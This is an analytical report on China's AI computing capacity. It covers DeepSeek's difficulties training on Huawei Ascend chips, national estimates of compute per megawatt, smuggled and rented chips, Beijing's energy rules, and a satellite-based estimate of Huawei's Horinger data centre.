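In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the company could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips* attributes the failure to unstable chips, slower connections between them and inferior software. These three accounts all retell the Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources, but SemiAnalysis also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

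Huawei's Pangu Team had announced its sparse model only three months earlier. Both accounts can be true, because Huawei chose a model to suit the chips and its team included the people who wrote the software, while DeepSeek wanted to train its own design. DeepSeek also trains in FP8, which Ascend chips did not support at the time.

Developers program Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. It includes the code that runs each mathematical operation on the chip, a compiler that arranges those operations, and a library for communication between chips. If CANN lacks an efficient version of an operation, developers have to use a slower one or write their own. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image and text model trained and served entirely on Ascend chips. The model's developers had to rebuild the code that runs its experts (subnetworks that each process part of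 the input) because the original was written for GPUs. Part of the image decoder also relied on a software package that does not exist for Ascend.

Analysts disagree about how mature CANN is. Epoch AI calls it far less mature than CUDA and expects Huawei's chips to perform below their peak rates in practice. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) found that only CANN and CUDA were ready to run DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release. A year earlier, only CUDA had been ready for the company's new models. By October, Shan and Patel (2026) described Huawei's ecosystem as "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*.

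The favourable evidence mostly concerns inference with DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek's own engineers have written much of the Ascend code for them. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that on 1 December the company released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend. Other developers may find more gaps in software support. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines the Ascend version of vLLM, another common serving program, and finds that it supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that which features it supports varies by version.

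### Models trained on domestic chips in 2026

The largest claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company. It reports training LongCat 2.0, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026) judged this feasible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and trained on at least 35 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950 series and suggests the 910B or a similar chip.

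Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip would have averaged 69 trillion useful operations per second, roughly a fifth of the peak of one 910C die. The estimate depends partly on Huawei's own 30 percent utilisation figure, so it cannot be used to confirm that figure. Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate.

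DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips for V4 is less clear. Reuters reported that the chips were used for some of the training, which could mean pretraining, which uses most of the computing, the lighter post-training that follows, or both. According to a Shenzhen government announcement, a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910Cs in June (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but still struggling with training.

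In July, a transcript leaked from a private investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang reportedly said that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to around 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the Huawei chips are 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems, they would draw about 23 megawatts. In an August analysis, Cunningham concluded that they could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but found no proof that DeepSeek had pretrained V4 on them.

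Cunningham considers four Ascend chips per GB300 a reasonable ratio for inference but far too favourable to Huawei for training, where the estimate is eight to ten. For example, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pretrain a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s would need about five. The Ascend run would use about 92 gigawatt-hours at Huawei's rated 1.56 kilowatts per chip. The GB300 run would use 10 to 12 gigawatt-hours, assuming 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's system would therefore do eight or nine times as much training with the same electricity.

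Peak FP8 computing per megawatt accounts for a factor of four or five of the difference between the clusters. The rest comes from the share of that peak each cluster delivers over the whole run, about 12 percent for the 950DT and 22 percent for the GB300. Both shares are modeled rather than measured. Cunningham's range for the length of the Ascend run is 33 to 146 days, so the run could use between 62 and 274 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

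For inference, Cunningham estimates that a GB300 generates 2.9 to 3.3 times as much text as a 950DT, and that the two use about the same energy per token. The energy estimate is hard to reconcile with the power ratings. To match the GB300's energy per token, the 950DT would have to draw only 0.5 to 0.7 kilowatts. The chip alone might draw that little, but the cabinet is rated at 1.56 kilowatts per chip. At that power, the 950DT would need 2.3 to 3.1 times as much energy per token as the GB300.

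DeepSeek plans a much larger Ascend cluster, with at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026) in September. At the Atlas 950's rated power, the chips would draw about 250 megawatts. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them because advanced memory is scarce, according to Outlook Business. The Bloomberg report said the chips were for inference, with no plans for training. Two months later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) suggested that the plan had changed. According to Li (2026), DeepSeek reportedly aims to train V5 on the Ascend 950 in 2027. Both articles describe an intention, and DeepSeek's attempt with R2 shows that such plans can fail.

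### How failures waste electricity

In a large training run, the chips have to exchange results at every step before any of them can continue, so if one chip fails, the others wait. Operators periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after a failure. The cluster then uses electricity again to repeat all the work done since that checkpoint.

The chips also draw power when idle. In Shan and Patel's test, a 950PR drew 203 watts with no program running, about a third of what Huawei's 950PR card draws at full load.

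Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Suppose each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A 1,000-chip cluster would then have a failure about every 50 hours, and a 50,000-chip cluster would have one about every hour. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes, a failure destroys five minutes of work on average. If restarting takes another 10 minutes, the small cluster loses 0.5 percent of its time and the large one about 25 percent.

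Slower chips increase the time lost to failures because a cluster needs more of them for the same computing power. In BF16, about 15,600 Blackwell chips match 50,000 910Cs. With the same reliability per chip, the Blackwell cluster would have a failure every 3.2 hours and lose about 8 percent of its time. Ascend chips may also fail more often, as the accounts of R2 suggest, but no public figures allow a comparison. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70 percent but doesn't give the starting rate.

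Utilisation figures usually leave out time when a run is stopped. Cunningham therefore applies a second factor, the share of time an Ascend cluster makes progress, and assumes it is 40 to 75 percent. At Pangu Ultra MoE's utilisation of 30 percent, this would reduce CloudMatrix's realised BF16 rate from 0.16 to between 0.06 and 0.12 exaFLOP/s per megawatt. Nvidia clusters lose time as well. Beam's drop from 21 to 18 percent reflects only slow steps after restarts, not the stoppages themselves.

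### How much software can change

Better software raises realised computing per megawatt on the same chips, and the published gains are large.

| System and task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend, dense training (Pangu Ultra) | 43% utilisation | 52% | 1.2 times |
| Ascend, sparse training (Pangu Ultra MoE) | 18.9% utilisation | 30.0% | 1.6 times |
| CloudMatrix, reading prompts, projected | 5,655 tokens per second per chip | 6,688 | 1.2 times |
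| Nvidia B200, serving DeepSeek V4 Pro | 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt | nearly 500,000 | 1.7 times |

Shan and colleagues measured the B200's gain at a fixed speed of 50 tokens per second per user and found that it took about six weeks. They also recorded a hundredfold improvement on AMD's MI355X in about a month, but that chip had started at an almost unusable one or two tokens per second. For a system that already works reasonably well, a gain of 1.2 to 1.7 times is more realistic.

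Huawei could not close the gap by tuning its software if Nvidia's customers also tuned theirs well. To match the GB200 NVL72 per megawatt in BF16, CloudMatrix would need 2.3 times the Nvidia system's utilisation. If the Nvidia system ran at 21 percent, CloudMatrix would need 48 percent, which Huawei has exceeded with a dense model but not with a sparse one. If the Nvidia system ran at 40 percent, CloudMatrix would need 92 percent, which is not achievable in a large training run.

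Training in FP8 instead of BF16 would nearly double the peak computing per megawatt of Huawei's Atlas 950, but Nvidia's chips gain about as much from the same change. DeepSeek already trains in FP8 on Nvidia chips, so its V5 model could be the first large test of whether the company's methods work on Huawei chips.

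## China's mix of chips and its electricity policy

Chinese companies run more than a dozen kinds of AI chip, bought at different times and under different export rules. Converting China's electricity use into computing capacity requires an average across all these chips, which depends on how many of each kind China has and how much power they draw. The conversion factor for CloudMatrix or the H20 alone does not represent the whole country.

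### Where China's computing comes from

ChinaTalk estimated China's stock of AI computing in early 2026 from company filings, shipment estimates, reports of smuggling and known rental deals. The total was 2.8 million H100e, about 14 percent of the AI computing that the leading chip designers have sold.

| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90 percent range, H100e | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, 600,000 910Bs |
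| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.5 million H20s |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | H100s, H200s, B200s |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Recent Nvidia chips, mostly in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Huawei supplied 77 percent of the domestic computing capacity. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller companies sold about 1.2 million chips in total, but those chips have less than half the computing capacity of Huawei's 650,000 910Cs. Chip counts are also a poor measure of computing capacity among legal imports, where H20s make up three quarters of the chips but just under half of the capacity.

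As a rough check on the total, a colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for their models and also arrived at 2.8 million. He warned that both estimates could contain errors that cancel out. A second rough check comes from a Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article, that put the country's AI computing at 1,590 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. The three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e, or about 1,800 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits. If the official figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, it is 12 percent lower.

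Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. One starts from public allegations that chips left the legal supply chain, which cover almost 300,000 H100e, and scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up most of the alleged computing capacity, and many of the allegations remain unproven in court. The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods gave estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e.

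The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

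These estimates mostly describe the stock at the end of 2025, and China has added many chips since. According to Phoenix's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026), the research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of the market, and 572,000 from Huawei, or 28 percent. Those shares imply a market of about 2 million chips in six months. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 to supply 880,000 H100e. At that ratio, the 572,000 Huawei chips add about 336,000 H100e.

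IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips is hard to reconcile with other reports. In May, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, and in July a US official described H200 exports as "minimal". IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the restricted B200 and B300. The chips would add about 100,000 H100e if all were H20s, or 1.7 million, almost as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025, if all were B200s.

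### How to calculate a national average

A state's average conversion factor is its total computing divided by its total power:

national factor = (computing of chip A + computing of chip B + …) ÷ (power of chip A + power of chip B + …)

A state with 90 megawatts of H20s and 10 megawatts of Nvidia's GB200 racks would get about 130 H100e per megawatt from the H20s and 1,250 from the GB200s, counting the power used by servers and networks.

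H20s: 90 × 130 = 11,700 H100e

GB200s: 10 × 1,250 = 12,500 H100e

national factor: 24,200 ÷ 100 = 242 H100e per megawatt

The correct way to calculate the power used by a mix of chips is to divide each chip's computing by its own factor and add the results. A simple average of the two factors, 130 and 1,250, gives 690, which is almost three times too high because it assumes that each chip uses half the power. Published estimates usually come in H100e, which makes it easy to weight the factors by each chip's share of the computing instead, but this gives an even higher figure of about 710.

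The next table does this for the chips inside China, using ChinaTalk's estimates. It leaves out a small number of AMD chips.

| Chips | Number | Computing, H100e | System power per chip, W | Total power, MW | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 1,154 | 1,726 | 130 |
| A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 832 | 265 | 380 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1,454 | 169 | 690 |
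| Smuggled | 378,000 | 452,000 | 1,526 | 577 | 780 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 728 | 437 | 460 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 1,456 | 946 | 530 |
| Other domestic | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 728 | 870 | 230 |
| All chips in China | 4.75 million | 1.8 million | – | 4,990 | 360 |

For the power figures, the A100 and A800 are assumed to have the same ratio of system power to chip power as the H100. The 910B is assumed to have half the system power of the 910C, which contains two similar dies, and the smaller companies' chips are assumed to have the same system power as the 910B. The smuggled chips are assumed to be a mix of H100s and B200s that matches ChinaTalk's totals.

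On these assumptions, China gets about 360 H100e from a megawatt of IT power, a little over half of the 688 that a megawatt of H100s provides. A simple average of the seven rows gives about 460, which is 27 percent too high. Caixin Global's *AI boom puts pressure on China's power grid* (2025) gives China's average PUE as 1.48 in 2023. If that is still the average, China gets about 240 H100e per megawatt the whole building draws.

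H20s, as well as Huawei's chips, lower China's average computing capacity per megawatt. The H20s supply 12 percent of the computing inside China but use 35 percent of the power, and without them the average would be about 480 H100e per megawatt. Because of them, China's foreign chips as a group do less peak arithmetic per megawatt (about 330 H100e) than its domestic chips (about 400). That order could change if the guess for the smaller Chinese companies is wrong. H100e also doesn't measure text generation, which is the H20's strength.

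Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty in the national factor, which runs from about 345 to 475 across Epoch AI's 90 percent range for smuggled chips. Halving the assumed power of the smaller companies' chips would raise the factor only to about 395. The factor will change with each year's purchases, so an analyst would need to update it regularly.

### Computing rented abroad

Rented computing, the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate, uses no Chinese electricity. A million H100e of it would draw roughly 800 to 1,500 megawatts of IT power at the efficiency of H100s or GB200s.

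This makes a state's electricity use an unreliable measure of its computing. Someone who measured the power of every AI data centre in China and multiplied it by the correct figure for computing per megawatt would still miss 36 percent of the computing that Chinese companies can use. Someone who divided all 2.8 million H100e by the power used inside China would get about 570 H100e per megawatt, and would overestimate the efficiency of hardware in China by 57 percent.

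Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider shows why renting is attractive. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Those chips provide about 37,500 H100e of peak computing and would draw about 30 megawatts at the GB200's system power. CloudMatrix systems in China would need about 69 megawatts to provide the same amount.

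The amount of compute China rents is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e and thinks the true number is probably close to the lower figure. The lower figure is the sum of the rentals journalists have reported. The upper figure is how much China could rent if it took everything on offer, calculated by taking the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting chips that are not for rent, such as those set aside for the leading American laboratories.

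Chinese companies seem able to use this computing for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay in sending data between countries, but during training the chips mainly need fast connections to one another, and they can all sit in the same building abroad.

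These arrangements were legal when Carnegie described them in May 2026, and many Chinese customers had reserved five to seven years of capacity. The US licensing rule of November 2026 will probably slow the growth of rented computing more than it reduces the capacity customers already have.

The rule also covers companies from other states under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Neither has an AI chip maker on Huawei's scale, so they would rely mostly on imported, smuggled or rented chips. If those were recent Nvidia models, the two countries' average computing per megawatt could be higher than China's.

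### The planning commission's efficiency rule

Beijing has its own rules on which chips companies may install, including one on energy. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was advising companies to use chips that met new efficiency standards. The H20 did not meet them, according to documents the newspaper had seen (recounted in Investing.com, *Nvidia China sales threatened by new environmental rules*, 2025).

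The official text is a July 2024 action plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, which the commission issued with three other agencies. It contains no threshold for AI chips. Under the plan, operators of new and expanded data centres are to use servers that reach at least the "energy-saving level" in two technical standards. This level is the middle of three grades in the commission's efficiency list for major energy-using products, *重点用能产品设备能效先进水平、节能水平和准入水平* (2024). The commission added servers and data centres to the list in February 2024.

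One of the two standards, GB 43630-2023, may not apply to AI servers. The Standardization Administration of China's *服务器能效限定值及能效等级* (2023), which appears to be a draft of that standard, covers general-purpose servers with one or two ordinary processors. It excludes high-performance computing systems and servers equipped only with accelerators. The limit that the H20 failed to meet may therefore come from the documents the Financial Times saw, and it does not appear to be public.

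We cannot tell which chips the rule favours without knowing its threshold. If the commission measures peak arithmetic per watt, the H20 scores poorly and Huawei's 910C scores about four times higher. If it measures the electricity needed to generate text, the H20 probably beats the Chinese chips. Two of Intel's AI chips also failed, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing’s New Green Rules* (2025), so the rule did not affect only Nvidia.

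The rule had little effect at first. The commission had not enforced it strictly, and it covered only new data centres, so some companies replaced older chips in existing ones with H20s. Nvidia was preparing a modified H20 that would comply but perform worse.

The plan also called for a national average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025, at most 1.25 for new large data centres and at most 1.2 in the national computing hubs, the regions where Beijing wants to concentrate the industry. A plan from May 2026 keeps the 1.25 and 1.2 limits, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Computing Boom Tests the Limits of Green Power, Experts Say*. Cutting PUE from 1.48 to 1.25 would yield 18 percent more computing per megawatt supplied to the building, far less than the differences between chips. A building full of H20s can easily meet the limit, because PUE doesn't measure how much computing the servers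 do with their electricity.

The commission seems to know this. The 2024 plan also calls for computing per unit of energy to reach "internationally advanced" levels by 2030, and the Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data centre operators, reports that Chinese agencies are responsible for setting minimum standards. A strict standard would exclude most current Chinese chips.

### Purchase bans and electricity subsidies

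Beijing's other policies have favoured domestic chips regardless of their efficiency. In early 2025, officials began privately urging Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent not to buy H20s, while those companies were increasing their orders. After Washington allowed sales to resume that summer, an account linked to state television said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced or safe, according to 3DTested's *China state media says Nvidia H20 GPUs are unsafe and outdated*. The ban on certain Nvidia chips followed in September. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic chips. Private companies can still buy foreign chips, but they need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, as China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) notes.

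The effect of buying Chinese chips on computing per megawatt depends on which foreign chip a company would otherwise have bought. Choosing 910Cs over H20s roughly quadruples peak arithmetic per megawatt, though it reduces memory bandwidth. Keeping out the H200 lowers computing per megawatt, because a megawatt of H200s provides about 690 H100e, compared with about 300 for a megawatt of Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinets. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November, the national average would rise from about 360 to about 410 H100e per megawatt.

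Local governments have meanwhile made domestic chips cheaper to run. Their discounts cut electricity bills by up to half, according to the Financial Times report that Wccftech and others retold. For a chip that needs more electricity than the H20 to generate the same text, the discount that would cancel the difference is

discount = 1 − 1 ÷ (relative electricity use)

or 23 percent at the low end of the range that the newspaper reported (1.3 times the electricity) and 33 percent at the high end (1.5 times). A full 50 percent discount therefore makes a Chinese chip's electricity cheaper per unit of text than an H20's at the normal price. It comes close to cancelling even the 2.3-fold gap in peak arithmetic between CloudMatrix and the GB200, which would take 57 percent.

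The discounts fit badly with the 2024 plan, which required regions to end the cheap electricity they had arranged for energy-intensive industries and proposed charging inefficient data centres more. Reducing dependence on Nvidia evidently mattered more than saving electricity. The subsidy changes who pays for the electricity but does not reduce the power the chips draw.

### Is China short of chips but not of power?

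A common explanation for this choice is that China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Tom's Hardware used it to explain why Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses a lot of power, suits the country. Figures for China as a whole support this explanation.

China's data centres used 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.4 percent of the country's electricity, according to Caixin Global. National consumption was therefore about 10,000 terawatt-hours. If all the AI chips in the national-average table ran at full power for a year, in buildings with a PUE of 1.48, they would use about 65 terawatt-hours, or 0.65 percent of national consumption. GB200s with the same peak computing would use about 19. China's less efficient chips would therefore use roughly 46 terawatt-hours more each year, less than half a percent of the country's electricity.

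New domestic chips do not add much to electricity demand either. The 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would draw about 1.9 gigawatts of IT power. With efficient cooling, they would use about 21 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2 percent of China's consumption in 2024.

China also seems to have unused space in its data centres. The 2024 plan aimed to fill just 60 percent of their capacity by the end of 2025 and in principle barred new large data centres from cities where the existing ones were less than half full. Many of these buildings probably can't cool racks as dense as Huawei's, so not all of the space is suitable for AI.

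Power could become a tighter limit by the end of the decade. Yicai Global cites a June 2026 forecast that China's data centres will use 500 to 700 terawatt-hours a year by then. Their use would grow by 24 to 31 percent a year from 2024, well above the 15 percent that China's State Council expected in its summary of the 2024 plan. It would equal 5 to 7 percent of China's total electricity use in 2024.

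A large national supply does not guarantee a connection at every site. New data centres in the computing hubs must get at least 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. Solar and wind output varies through the day while AI clusters draw power around the clock, so operators need storage, backup from the grid or certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere. These requirements can delay a project even in a province with surplus generation. The discounts suggest that operators worry about the price of electricity even where supply is ample.

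For now, chip supply limits China's computing capacity more than electricity does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 production to supply 23 million H100e, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Running enough of Huawei's current mix of chips to match Nvidia's output would take about 50 gigawatts of IT power and about 550 terawatt-hours a year, roughly four times what all of China's data centres used in 2024. At that scale, the chips' inefficiency would seriously strain the grid, but Huawei would first have to make about 39 million of them.

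## Estimating the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre from satellite images

Estimating a data centre's computing capacity requires knowing how much power it has and which chips it runs. Epoch AI attempted this for Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, starting from satellite images of the roofs. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips running there amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

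### From cooling equipment to megawatts

A building needs enough cooling equipment to remove the heat from its servers at full load. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From a unit's type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans, the model predicts how much heat it can remove. Analysts identify the units by eye, which works best with images of 30 centimetres per pixel or finer, and then calculate

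IT power = heat capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which isn't IT power.

Epoch AI checked the first half of this formula on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it, and each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, and by industry convention every three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts:

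144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model was almost exactly right in both cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the prediction, depending on its operating conditions, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. Epoch AI had partly tuned the model on those same cases, so its general margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in 80 percent of cases, is a safer guide to the model's accuracy.

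Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Cottier and Bye relied mainly on this model for Horinger. For American sites, researchers can often also use air-quality permits, which local governments publish and which list the backup generators. Chinese substations are also harder to assess from satellite images, since many are inside plain rectangular buildings.

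The three-storey buildings in the campus's three zones, West, South and North, are nearly identical except for their roofs. An image from August 2026 shows one North building with three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another with no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and need more cooling than this, so Cottier and Bye left out the North zone. That left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. The model estimates their total IT power at 286 megawatts.

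### From 286 megawatts to 81,000 H100-equivalents

The cooling could support 286 megawatts of servers if Huawei filled every rack. The reported occupancy rate for racks in the Horinger New Area, the surrounding development zone, is about 76 percent, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies that rate to Huawei's buildings. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings to 216 megawatts.

The occupancy rate is one of the weaker parts of this estimate, because it describes the whole zone and counts racks, although an AI rack can draw many times as much power as a rack of ordinary servers. Huawei's three AI buildings now running would have 224 megawatts of servers and about 107,000 H100e if full, or 112 megawatts and about 53,000 H100e at 50 percent occupancy. National figures don't help in choosing between these estimates. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026)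 maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres. It calls the assumption that China's data centres stand empty "lazy", and reports that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

The next step is to work out which buildings are running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured "ghosts" around the fans suggest that they are spinning, because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment and a moving blade appears in a different place in each. Parked cars and the absence of construction work also suggest that a building is in use. These signs suggest that three buildings, with a combined capacity of 170 megawatts, were running by August. Building 2 looked finished but not yet running. According to a local government announcement, it passed a completion step around 23 September, and Epoch AI allows three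 more months for installing servers.

| Building | Zone | Start of operation | IT power, MW | Computing, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| Running now | | | 170 | 81,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 | 37,000 |

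Each start date is that of the first image showing signs of operation, so a building may have started some weeks earlier. Building 5 accounts for almost half of the running total, so a mistake about its cooling would matter more than a mistake about any other building's.

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre, so Cottier and Bye assumed that the buildings contain Ascends, because Huawei owns the site and sells its own chips. They chose the Ascend models based on what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. That gave a mix of 910Cs and older 910Bs for Building 1, and only 910Cs for the rest. Dividing the power by the system power per chip yields about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or an average of roughly 1,510 watts per chip. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis's figures for CloudMatrix, which imply 1,456 watts for a 910C.

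At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs supply about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs supply most of the rest. As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the number of 910Cs with Huawei's total sales of the chip, about 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Horinger would need 11 percent of them, which is plausible for a flagship site. The check can rule out an impossible count but cannot confirm the estimate, because the choice of chips was based on the same sales records.

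The published range runs from less than half the central estimate to 1.7 times it. Uncertainty about power explains only part of this spread. If the logarithms of the power errors are normally distributed, a factor of 1.4 at 80 percent confidence becomes about 1.54 at 90 percent, which would give a range of 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. Uncertainty about occupancy and chip types presumably explains the rest.

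### Horinger and Colossus 2

Dividing Horinger's computing by its power gives the site's conversion factor:

81,000 H100e ÷ 170 MW = 476 H100e per megawatt

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Analysts did not have to guess its chips, because SpaceX described them in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors drawing 210 megawatts, then 110,000 GB300s drawing 220, and then at least 220,000 more GB300s drawing over 400. Epoch AI takes these figures to be server power and adds 14 percent for other IT equipment:

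(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW

The 440,000 chips supply about 1.11 million H100e, or about 1,175 H100e per megawatt. The cooling equipment suggests around 850 megawatts and the gas turbines around 900, which supports the figure from the filing. This is also a rare full-scale test of the cooling model, whose estimate was about 10 percent below the filing's figure.

Colossus 2 thus has 14 times Horinger's computing capacity on 5.6 times the power. A more recent Epoch AI overview, which seems to include a further expansion, lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 megawatts. That would give it 18 times Horinger's capacity, but its capacity per megawatt would be almost unchanged, at 1,184 H100e.

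The factor for Colossus rests on better evidence than the one for Horinger, because the company itself reported both the number of chips and the power. For Horinger, Epoch AI assumed a chip and its power draw to convert megawatts to H100e, so dividing the result by the megawatts only recovers that assumption. The figure of 476 H100e per megawatt is reasonable for a building full of 910Cs, but it isn't evidence that Horinger contains them.

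### Errors in hardware and errors in power

Suppose an analyst knew that Horinger had 170 megawatts running but assumed chips like those at Colossus 2:

170 MW × 1,175 = 200,000 H100e

Applying Colossus 2's factor to Horinger therefore gives an estimate 2.5 times too high. Applying Horinger's factor to Colossus 2 would give about 450,000 H100e, or 40 percent of the true figure. The shortfall of 660,000 H100e is eight times Horinger's capacity.

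An error of a factor of 1.4 in the power is much smaller, and would put Horinger's running buildings at 121 to 238 megawatts and their computing at 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, power estimates would be off by a factor of 2.5 at fewer than one in a thousand sites. Fairwater suggests that large errors are more common than that. An analyst can often catch them by checking whether equipment drawing that much power would fit in the building, but a wrong assumption about the chip is harder to detect from the building's exterior.

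When an analyst adds up many sites, errors in the power estimates partly cancel because some are too high and others too low. Across 25 sites of equal size with independent errors, the typical error in the total would shrink from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.07. But using the computing capacity per megawatt of Nvidia chips for domestic Chinese chips would overestimate every site, so the total would still be 2.5 times too high.

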